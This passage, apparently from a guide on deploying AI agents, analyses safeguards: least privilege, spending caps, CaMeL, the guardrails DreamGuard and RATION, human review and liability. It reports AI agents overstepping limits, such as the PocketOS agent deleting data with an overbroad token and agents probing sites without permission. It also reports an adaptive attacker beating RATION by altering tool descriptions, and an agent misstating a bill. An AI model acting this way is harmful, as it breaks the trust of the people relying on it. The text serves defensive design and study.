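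**Least privilege** gives an agent only the access its task requires. It would have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a token that allowed far more than managing web domains. The drawback is that the agent may get stuck on cases nobody planned for, and someone has to keep the permissions up to date. OpenAI suggests credentials that cover a single task and soon expire, with a pause for approval when a legitimate task needs more. Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. In Tallam's design, an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session.

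**A sandbox** is a closed environment in which an agent can run code and delete files without touching live systems. Working in a sandbox barely limits a coding agent, because someone can test its work there and release it later. Agent C can practise in a sandbox, but it can't pay a real supplier from one. A sandbox with an open internet connection can still leak whatever data the company puts in it.

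**A spending cap** limits what an agent can pay out, at the price of sending larger cases to staff.

**A delay** makes an action reversible for a while, as Railway's 48-hour wait now does for deletions. It helps only if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. Holding C's payments for a day would do little harm, since suppliers often wait weeks for their money, but holding B's refunds that long would remove much of the benefit of settling them at two in the morning. Software can also respond in ways other than allowing or refusing an action. Tallam lists six, including changing the action's details, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling it back.

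**Splitting the work** among narrow agents keeps any one of them from having full access. One agent could read C's invoices while another, which never opens the mailbox, sends the payments. Tallam would let an agent pass on only part of its own authority, so that a chain of agents can do only what every member is allowed to do. If the first agent may authorise up to $5,000 and the second up to $20,000, the pair can pay at most $5,000. But a split system takes more work to build, and the reading agent can still pass a fraudster's account number to the paying agent.

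A company can also refuse to connect tools it doesn't trust. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested a rule-based check on 16 tools. They had altered half of them to do something malicious without changing their descriptions. The check classified 14 of the 16 correctly when it used the tool's description, a record of its calls to the operating system, and the effects of a trial run. Adding an analysis of the source code exposed more of the dangerous behaviour but also made the check reject more harmless tools.

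### A spending cap on Agent C

Suppose the company limits the loss from any one failure to $20,000. Staff handle larger payments, and C stops whenever its unchecked payments add up to $20,000. With only a cap on each payment, C could send fifty payments of $20,000.

At a probability of 1 in 20,000, the rare failure now costs an average of $1 per task instead of $50. The extra work for staff reduces C's benefit from $60 to $45. Ordinary failures still cost $10, so the expected net benefit is

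$45 − $10 − $1 = $34

instead of $0. In general, a limit pays when it removes more expected loss than value. This one removes $49 of expected loss and $15 of value.

The cap also makes the decision much less dependent on a probability that the company doesn't know:

| Probability of the rare failure | Net benefit per task without the cap | Net benefit per task with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | $45 | $34.90 |
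| 1 in 20,000 | $0 | $34 |
| 1 in 2,000 | −$450 | $25 |

If the failure is rarer than about 1 in 65,000, the cap costs more than it saves on average. A company with $500,000 in reserves might still want the cap, because it could not survive the full loss. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, lowering the cap to $5,000 would save just another 75 cents per task, so it would be worthwhile only if the extra staff work cost less than that.

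### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a broader design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

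An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The rule is also inspired by a guideline for Chromium browser programmers, which Willison describes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). Since 2019, the guideline has allowed them to combine at most two of untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta illustrates the rule with three imaginary agents. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it must ask before it books anything. A research assistant can visit any website and fill in forms, so it runs in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent can change live systems, so it reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

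In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison recommends the rule as the best practical advice available, partly because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Posting later as simonw, he objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to anything private. The gym incident is an example, since that agent had no special access. Meta's definition partly answers this objection by counting sensitive systems along with private data, so an agent that truly lacks the second property can't change anything important. But it is hard to know which systems are sensitive, and the gym's booking page probably wouldn't have seemed so.

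Deciding which input to trust is also hard. A customer database looks internal, but anyone can write to it by filling in the company's contact form. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted material should count as untrusted too, or the next agent may follow an instruction that the first one copied.

The rule also doesn't account for the size of a loss. B and C both have all three properties, so both need supervision, whether the payment is $20 or $1,000,000. C would break the rule even with its $20,000 cap. The rule is therefore a quick way to find designs that need more protection, but not a way to decide how much protection is worth paying for. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes.

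### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, lets an agent use untrusted material without following instructions hidden in it. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, extracts details such as an invoice number from outside material. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against the company's rules before each tool call. A hidden instruction in an invoice can change one of the extracted details, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL would not by itself detect a well-made false invoice, because it would treat the fraudster's account number like any other extracted detail.

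CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, found a much larger drop when they ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 62.5% to 0.2%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 86.0% to 42.5%. On AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans because of what they find, CaMeL completed no tasks, while the undefended agent completed 68.3%.

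Du and colleagues were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own system, and the choice of model may explain part of the gap. But a program written before the agent has read anything is poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL should therefore work better for Agent C, which follows much the same steps for every invoice, than for an agent that does open-ended research.

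### Trade-off curves and thresholds

A trade-off curve shows how much usefulness a company gives up for each gain in safety. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the data for one in *DreamGuard*. DreamGuard is a small model that predicts where an agent's next action will lead and stops the action if the predicted risk is too high. The researchers tested it and several other guardrails on an agent running GPT-5.1 with simulated tools, using 48 unsafe cases to measure the safety rate and 52 harmless ones to measure the utility rate.

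| Guardrail | Unsafe cases that ended safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

SafePred and GuardAgent do worse than DreamGuard on both safety and utility, so on this evidence there is no reason to choose either. TRACES and TS-Guard match its utility but are less safe, although TS-Guard is behind by only three cases. That leaves a choice between DreamGuard and no guardrail. DreamGuard raised the safety rate from 18.75% to 72.92%, cutting unsafe outcomes from 39 to 13. It also lowered the utility rate from 94.23% to 90.38%, a loss of two harmless tasks. If a harmless task is worth $10, that loss averages about 38 cents per task. Since DreamGuard prevents two thirds of the unsafe outcomes, it is worth using if unsafe outcomes without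 a guardrail would cost the company more than about 58 cents per task on average.

Each guardrail in the table gives an action a risk score and stops the action if the score reaches a threshold, so a different threshold could give different results. Lowering the threshold stops more unsafe actions but also more harmless ones.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's threshold using runs known to be safe. They take the highest score in each run, sort these scores, and choose the threshold that gives the share of false alarms they will tolerate. With 100 safe runs and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 96th lowest score, so five runs would set off an alarm. For the 100-case test they set the tolerance at 60%, which is surprisingly high given that only two harmless tasks were lost.

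The best threshold depends on what the action is worth and what it could lose. If an action is worth *v*, and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, stopping it makes sense when

*p* > *v* / *L*

A guardrail should stop an action worth $60 that could lose $20,000 once the probability of that loss reaches 0.3%, which is the action's value divided by the possible loss. By the same calculation, it should stop a refund worth $8 to the company that could lose $150 only at about 5.3%. A single threshold for every agent would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others. The calculation works only if the guardrail's score is a real probability, and many guardrail scores are not.

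### Combining uncertain warnings

Applying a threshold to each warning separately can miss a danger that is clear only when the warnings are combined. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the other does. With a threshold of 50%, both pass. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent and reaches a maximum of 70% if they are never both confidential, which is above the threshold in either case.

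The method calculates this worst case for a whole run, without assuming that the warnings are independent, and compares it with one overall threshold. In tests on runs of computer commands, it caught every violation at thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, while separate thresholds caught 72%, 70% and 94% respectively.

These results show that the faster calculation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would stop. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random and counted a run as a violation if its exactly calculated worst-case risk was above the threshold. Their "utility" score, which was 100% on these runs, is the share of blocks that were correct, so it can't be compared with DreamGuard's. On long runs, the worst-case risk can rise towards 100% even when each warning is weak, and the method would then block nearly everything.

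### Risk budgets

An agent can cause harm using only permitted actions. Du and colleagues describe a hidden instruction that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together they keep the service offline. Their system, RATION, limits what an agent can do over a whole task. RATION's budgets are based on things that software can measure directly, while the risk budget in TAS depends on estimated risk scores.

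Before a task starts, RATION uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend in total. It also uses records of similar past tasks to decide which tools to allow and how many tool calls, changes and units of text are normal. By default, it sets the budget for each of these three at the level that 95% of the past tasks stayed within.

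RATION blocks any action that breaks a limit set in the request or uses a tool that isn't on the allowed list. If an agent exceeds a budget based on past tasks, RATION pauses the action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the budget by half. An agent that still chooses the action can continue, so these budgets work more like instructions than a hard cap.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four benchmarks. On DTap, the hardest benchmark, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the agent still completed about 80% of its tasks when nobody attacked it. A defence that restricts the agent's tools more severely reduced the success rate further, to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 29.0% of its tasks.

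Most of the protection came from the simplest limits. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time with no defence. Limits on single actions, based on the request, reduced this to 22.4%, limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%, and the list of allowed tools reduced it to 5.9%. The budgets based on past tasks reduced it to 1.4%, but they also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. A company could therefore start with the simple limits and add the budgets only where a successful attack would do serious damage.

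Budgets can also prevent unsafe actions when nobody is attacking the agent. In 12 tasks where a web page was missing, the undefended agent did something unsafe in 10, mostly by probing other parts of the site without permission. With RATION, it did nothing unsafe in any of the 12.

### Why results may not carry over

DreamGuard performed considerably worse on unfamiliar tasks. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark Lin and colleagues used to train it and set its thresholds, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones.

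Unsafe cases are also much rarer in ordinary work than in a test where they make up about half of all cases. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 tasks are unsafe. At its AgentDojo rates, DreamGuard would catch about eight of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. OpenAI warns that staff can be driven to less supervised tools when controls get in the way of legitimate work, so a guardrail with too many false alarms could make a company less safe. A company can estimate its own false-alarm rate by running the guardrail on records of past tasks before letting it block anything.

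RATION also depends on past records, which a new agent doesn't have. When Du and colleagues replaced the real records with ones from runs on invented requests, the share of ordinary tasks completed on one benchmark, ASB, fell from 80.0% to 48.3%, while protection against attacks hardly changed.

Attackers also adapt to a defence once they know how it works. On DTap's telecom tasks, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded against RATION 6.4% of the time. When Du and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 200 attempts per task and feedback after each, its success rate was 15.7%. It succeeded by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION trusts. In one case, the agent looked up a bill of $75.89 and told the customer it was $80. Restoring the original descriptions before each task reduced the rate to 1.2%. Willison reports that in a study of twelve published defences, attackers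 who kept adapting got past most of them nearly every time.

A spending cap is less exposed to these problems because it doesn't have to recognise an attack. A new kind of false invoice may fool C more often, but if the payment system enforces C's $20,000 limit, each failure can cost no more than $20,000.

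## Human approval, gradual release and monitoring

A spending cap limits the losses Agent C can cause without anyone having to judge whether a payment is right. A company can also have people check C's work, which could stop it from paying a false invoice of any size. How much this helps depends on when they check and how often they notice mistakes.

### Four forms of supervision

| Form | Cost in staff time | Delay | Errors it can catch |
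|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | High, and grows with each step | The agent waits at every step | Any visible error, before it takes effect |
| Approval of critical actions | Moderate | The agent waits only at listed actions | Errors in the listed actions |
| Live supervision | A person's attention for the whole run | Little | A run that gradually goes wrong |
| Later audit | Low, if staff check a sample | None | Repeated errors, after they have taken effect |

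If staff had to approve every refund, Agent B's night-time customers would have to wait until morning. A company can avoid most of this delay by requiring approval only for listed actions. IMDA suggests listing actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Such a list can miss harm that nobody foresaw, or harm that builds up from many small permitted actions.

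Live supervision works only if the person can react in time. Someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to stop the deletion. An audit happens after the agent has acted, but it takes little work. B settles about 385 refunds a week, and an auditor who checks 5% of them sees about 19. If B gets one in ten refunds wrong, the auditor has an 86% chance of seeing at least one error within a week, but that chance falls to 17% if B gets one in a hundred wrong.

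One product can combine several safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding when a person should check an agent's work during a long task. Each check takes time, but a late check leaves more steps to search for the error and more work to redo. The method finds the quickest schedule from the agent's chance of success at each step and the time each check and repair takes. The researchers tested it with 48 people supervising a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at the calculated points took 13.54%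 less time than checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it.

The calculation assumes that people always recognise an error when they check, but in the researchers' own preliminary study with real agents, users failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs.

### How often people miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many warnings or requests that they stop reading them. Both make a reviewer less useful than the company expects.

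Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of approval fatigue among people using a coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one routine permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

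An automated check sold by Anthropic, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Human reviewers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The reviewers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated.

People can approve too much even in a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

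| Method | Requests per person | Total time | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model approves some, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules did worst because people mostly avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked about excess actions, they approved two thirds of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since many users might welcome a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But even among people asked to approve each action individually, 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

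Automation bias is easier to see when the work looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, but the programmers had been told that these covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

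Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure made people more careful, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These samples are small, so it is unclear how quickly the effect fades.

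*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, so even a careful reviewer may have lacked the necessary information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

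More explanation doesn't always solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who read in an agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

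### Making review more effective

Asking a human reviewer to approve fewer actions can make a company safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guardrail that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. A reviewer who receives five hundred may approve them without reading them. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Their agreement on 125 actions was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52.

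How carefully users review a request also seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A rejection may only reflect a different preference, but it suggests that the user read the plan. For single actions, IMDA reports that Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands, including any side effects, in plain language.

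IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because few objections and fast answers may mean that reviewers aren't reading the requests. Few objections can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If C makes one mistake in 200 payments, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. A company can learn more by planting false invoices, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, with a safeguard that stops them from being paid. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true detection rate for that kind of invoice is probably between 67% and 89%.

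Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that reviewers may also get worse at their job over the years. They draw on the "irony of automation", described by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, that operators get less practice at taking over from a machine the more it does. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up their own skills in the work they check. Their case rests on research into other kinds of automation and early studies of AI, and they have not tested these remedies on agents.

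### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study also measured how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users.

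The study found that people were less involved in more complex tasks. On Anthropic's public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something needs correcting. The agent helps by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

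A less favourable interpretation is that people get tired of approving actions and supervise least where the work is hardest to check. Even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users made 17% of them because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions, in which case the rise in automatic approval would partly reflect who kept using the agent.

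The study does not record how many harmful actions users caught or missed, so it cannot settle the question. Anthropic acknowledges that the default settings push new users towards approving each action, and its figures for human involvement are again upper limits. Most of the evidence also comes from software, where mistakes are easier to catch. Anthropic's later experiment with dangerous commands supports its case against approving every action, but it also makes the low interruption rate less reassuring, because people who miss a dangerous command when asked about it directly may also miss one while watching a longer run.

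### Agent C with a reviewer

Whether a reviewer is worth paying for depends on the share of failures the reviewer catches. Without a payment cap, C brings a benefit of $60 per task and has an expected loss of $60, so its net benefit is zero. With a reviewer, it becomes

net benefit = *B* − *r* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

where *B* is the benefit, *r* is the cost of review, *q* is the share of failures caught and *L* is the expected loss without review. If a reviewer costs $15 per task and catches 80% of failures, the result is

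$60 − $15 − 0.2 × $60 = $33

| Share of failures caught | Net benefit per task |
|---|---|
| 80% | $33 |
| 30% | $3 |
| 25% | $0 |
| 13.6% | about −$7 |

Review saves money only if it prevents more loss than it costs, so the break-even rate is $15 / $60, or 25%. The last row uses the rate from Anthropic's experiment. Checking an invoice is different from approving a computer command, so C's reviewer could do much better, but the company shouldn't assume a rate of 80% without measuring it.

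The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches ordinary and rare failures equally often, which is optimistic because fraudsters design false invoices to look genuine. If the reviewer catches 80% of ordinary failures but only 10% of rare ones, review prevents $13 of expected loss per task and costs $15.

At an 80% catch rate, the reviewer gives nearly the same net benefit as the $20,000 cap, which gives $34. The reviewer cuts the chance of the $1,000,000 loss over a year of 2,000 invoices from nearly 10% to about 2%, while the cap removes that loss entirely. If the rare failure is ten times more likely than the company thinks, C loses $57 per task with the reviewer but still gains $25 with the cap. Adding the reviewer to the cap would waste money, because the remaining expected loss is $11 per task, less than the reviewer costs.

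Reviewing only critical payments may work better than reviewing every payment. Suppose the rare failure can happen only when a supplier's bank details are new or have changed, as they are for one invoice in ten. Reviewing only those invoices costs an average of $1.50 per task. If the reviewer catches 80% of the rare failures, the expected loss from them falls from $50 to $10, and C's net benefit is $38.50. The reviewer also sees a tenth as many requests, and can phone the supplier instead of judging the invoice by its appearance.

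### How Dayos divides its IT tickets

Dayos used this kind of selective approval when it replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Its three questions, about how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could review each step, sorted the tickets into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolves the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
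| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the first tier, the agent proposes a solution and the user accepts it or objects, and this continues until the user closes the ticket. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. In the second tier, the agent checks logs and queries the connected systems before writing a diagnosis for the engineer. Dayos says it may let the agent do some third-tier work once safeguards improve.

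The division puts engineers' time where an error would do more harm, but the boundaries are debatable. Granting an access request needs no engineer, even though it can be much the same as changing someone's permissions, which is off limits. The user who confirms a first-tier action is also the person asking for access, so they are a poor check on whether they should have it.

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences for the old system. It is reporting on its own product, and the figure doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent or of the engineers' and auditors' time. The share of automated work is also uncertain. A later company announcement, *Dayos launches Athena as Oracle, Workday AMS replacement*, carried in Vietnam Investment Review, says the agent resolves 60% of *first-tier* tickets on its own. If the first tier makes up 60% of all tickets,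 that would be 36% of the total.

### Releasing an agent in stages

A company can use the first months of a release to learn how the agent behaves before much depends on it, though the company gets a smaller benefit during that time.

The safest first stage is shadow running, in which the agent does real work but its decisions don't take effect. C would prepare payments that nobody sent, while clerks paid the same invoices as usual. The company would pay for the work twice, but it could compare C's payments with the clerks'. It couldn't learn how suppliers would react to C's mistakes, and it would learn little about attacks, because criminals have little reason to target an agent that can't yet send money.

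In the next stage, C could pay a few long-standing suppliers, with a low cap and a clerk approving each payment. The company can then add suppliers, raise the cap or remove approvals. Making one change at a time helps it identify the cause of any new problem.

An organization should set the criteria for expanding an agent's use before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that wants to continue may explain away the failures. For example, C might move out of shadow running if it gets no more than 5 of 1,000 invoices wrong. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has about a 62% chance of passing. At 1%, the chance falls to about 7%. The test is therefore fairly good at rejecting an agent with twice the expected error rate, but it will often delay a good one.

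According to IMDA, GovTech released coding agents in phases, starting in October 2025 with its own employees, on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. It did not let the agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested a way to connect to approved tools only. The second phase extends the agents to other government agencies and later to contractors. GovTech also learned that constant approval requests were a burden, so it let users run some commands in a sandbox without them.

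Anthropic expanded its automated check in stages too. It first offered the check as a preview to one group of customers and advised them, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, to use it in isolated environments. In August 2026, the check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, though large business customers still had to turn it on. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

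### What a clean trial can't show

A small trial usually reveals common failures but will probably miss rare ones. If C gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, it has about a 92% chance of making at least one mistake in 500. C's rare failure, at a rate of 1 in 20,000, has only about a 2.5% chance of appearing in the same trial. Even 500 perfect runs would only put the failure rate below 0.6% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

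The effect on the decision is surprisingly small. Suppose, as before, that the company thinks the rare failure is equally likely to have a rate of 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000, and that C has no cap or reviewer. After a trial without the rare failure, the company can update these probabilities by how likely each rate made that result:

| Invoices without the rare failure | Chance that the rate is 1 in 2,000 | Expected net benefit per task |
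|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −$135 |
| 500 | 28% | −$111 |
| 2,000 | 16% | −$53 |
| 4,650 | 5% | $0 |

The company would need more than two years of invoices without the failure before C broke even. During that time, it would risk the loss it was trying to learn about. It should therefore keep the cap, however well the trial goes, unless it finds better evidence than the absence of the failure.

Near misses can provide some of that evidence. If C accepts a false invoice and a clerk stops it, the company learns of a weakness without losing $1,000,000. The company can learn more by planting false invoices itself, since it doesn't have to wait for a criminal to send one.

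### Monitoring and withdrawal

The company can learn from near misses only if it records them. For each payment, C's log should include the invoice, every tool call, the model version, who approved the payment and what that person saw. C should not be able to change the log. The company can record the cause of each failure and near miss in a separate incident log.

Software can monitor the records continuously and alert staff when an agent tries to open a system it isn't authorized to use or keeps repeating a failed tool call. These alerts can cause fatigue too. IMDA suggests stopping the agent after the most serious alerts and leaving minor ones for a scheduled review. It also advises blocking an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

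The company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw C or return it to an earlier stage. Triggers could include any payment to an unverified account, an error rate twice that of the trial, or reviewers catching fewer than 25% of planted invoices. Withdrawal is only practical if someone can still do the work by hand. IMDA warns that staff may forget how, so clerks should keep paying some invoices themselves.

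An agent needs new tests when it is changed, even if nothing has gone wrong. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to the instructions and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. When C's supplier updates the model, the company can rerun C on stored invoices, including those it once got wrong, and then return it to shadow running for a while. The old record is still some evidence about the invoices and the payment system, but the new model would have to process most of the 4,650 clean invoices in the table.

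## Who pays when an agent causes harm

How much a company spends on limits and reviewers depends partly on how much of an agent's harm it would have to pay for. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an external cost. A company that collects the whole benefit of an agent but bears only part of the loss will accept too much risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns its deployer $10 per task and causes an expected loss of $12, of which outsiders bear $8:

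- net benefit to the deployer: $10 − $4 = $6
- net benefit to everyone: $10 − $12 = −$2

The company would deploy this agent even though it does more harm than good, but it would not do so if it had to pay the full $12.

Full liability can also stop a beneficial use of an agent. Suppose a charity's agent helps tenants claim housing benefits. Each case saves the charity $2 in staff time and is worth $10 to the tenant, while the expected loss from wrong advice is $5. If the charity has to pay for every error, it loses $3 per case and will probably withdraw the agent, even though the charity and the tenant together would gain $7. A business could charge its customers for some of that benefit, but a charity may need a grant to cover its loss.

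Liability also has less effect on a company that can't pay in full. If a company with $500,000 causes others to lose $1,000,000, it can pay only half, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

### When a deployer is negligent

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner should take a precaution if

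*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a company runs Agent C for clients and pays invoices from their accounts, so the clients bear any losses. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the $20,000 cap described earlier costs $15 per task and prevents $49 of expected loss. Under Hand's formula, the company would be negligent without the cap. It would not need to add a reviewer as well, because a reviewer would cost more than the remaining expected loss.

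The formula is hard to apply to agents because *P* is very uncertain. If the true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, the cap prevents only $4.90 of expected loss, and the company can reasonably leave it out. A court would have to decide whether leaving it out was reasonable without a reliable failure rate, and after a loss that makes the danger look obvious.

Several parties may also have been able to prevent the same harm. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway could have applied its 48-hour delay to software commands, PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, and the coding tool could have blocked destructive commands. Each precaution seems inexpensive compared with the loss, so all three parties could be careless under the formula, which doesn't determine how much each should pay.

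Even a careful company can leave other people with losses. With the cap in place, C's clients still bear an expected loss of $11 per task. If C earned the company only $8 per task after paying for the cap, C would do more harm than good, but the company would not be negligent. Strict liability would make the company pay for its clients' losses, which would give it a reason to stop using C.

### Blaming the agent

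*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned an airline chatbot that told a passenger he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, although the airline's website stated elsewhere that he couldn't. According to the small claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

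The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a court could use similar reasoning to hold a company to a refund that Agent B wrongly promised.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since ruled out a similar defence. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It does not make the defendant automatically liable. If a fraudster tricked C, the company could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the trick, or that the model developer was partly to blame. Years of published research on prompt injection would make the first argument difficult.

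Court rulings on agents that take actions are harder to find. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* to pursue a discrimination claim against a company that sells screening software to employers. The judge accepted that the company could be liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over an agent that shops through customers' Amazon accounts. That dispute is about whether the agent may access the site without Amazon's permission, so it may not settle who pays for a mistaken purchase.

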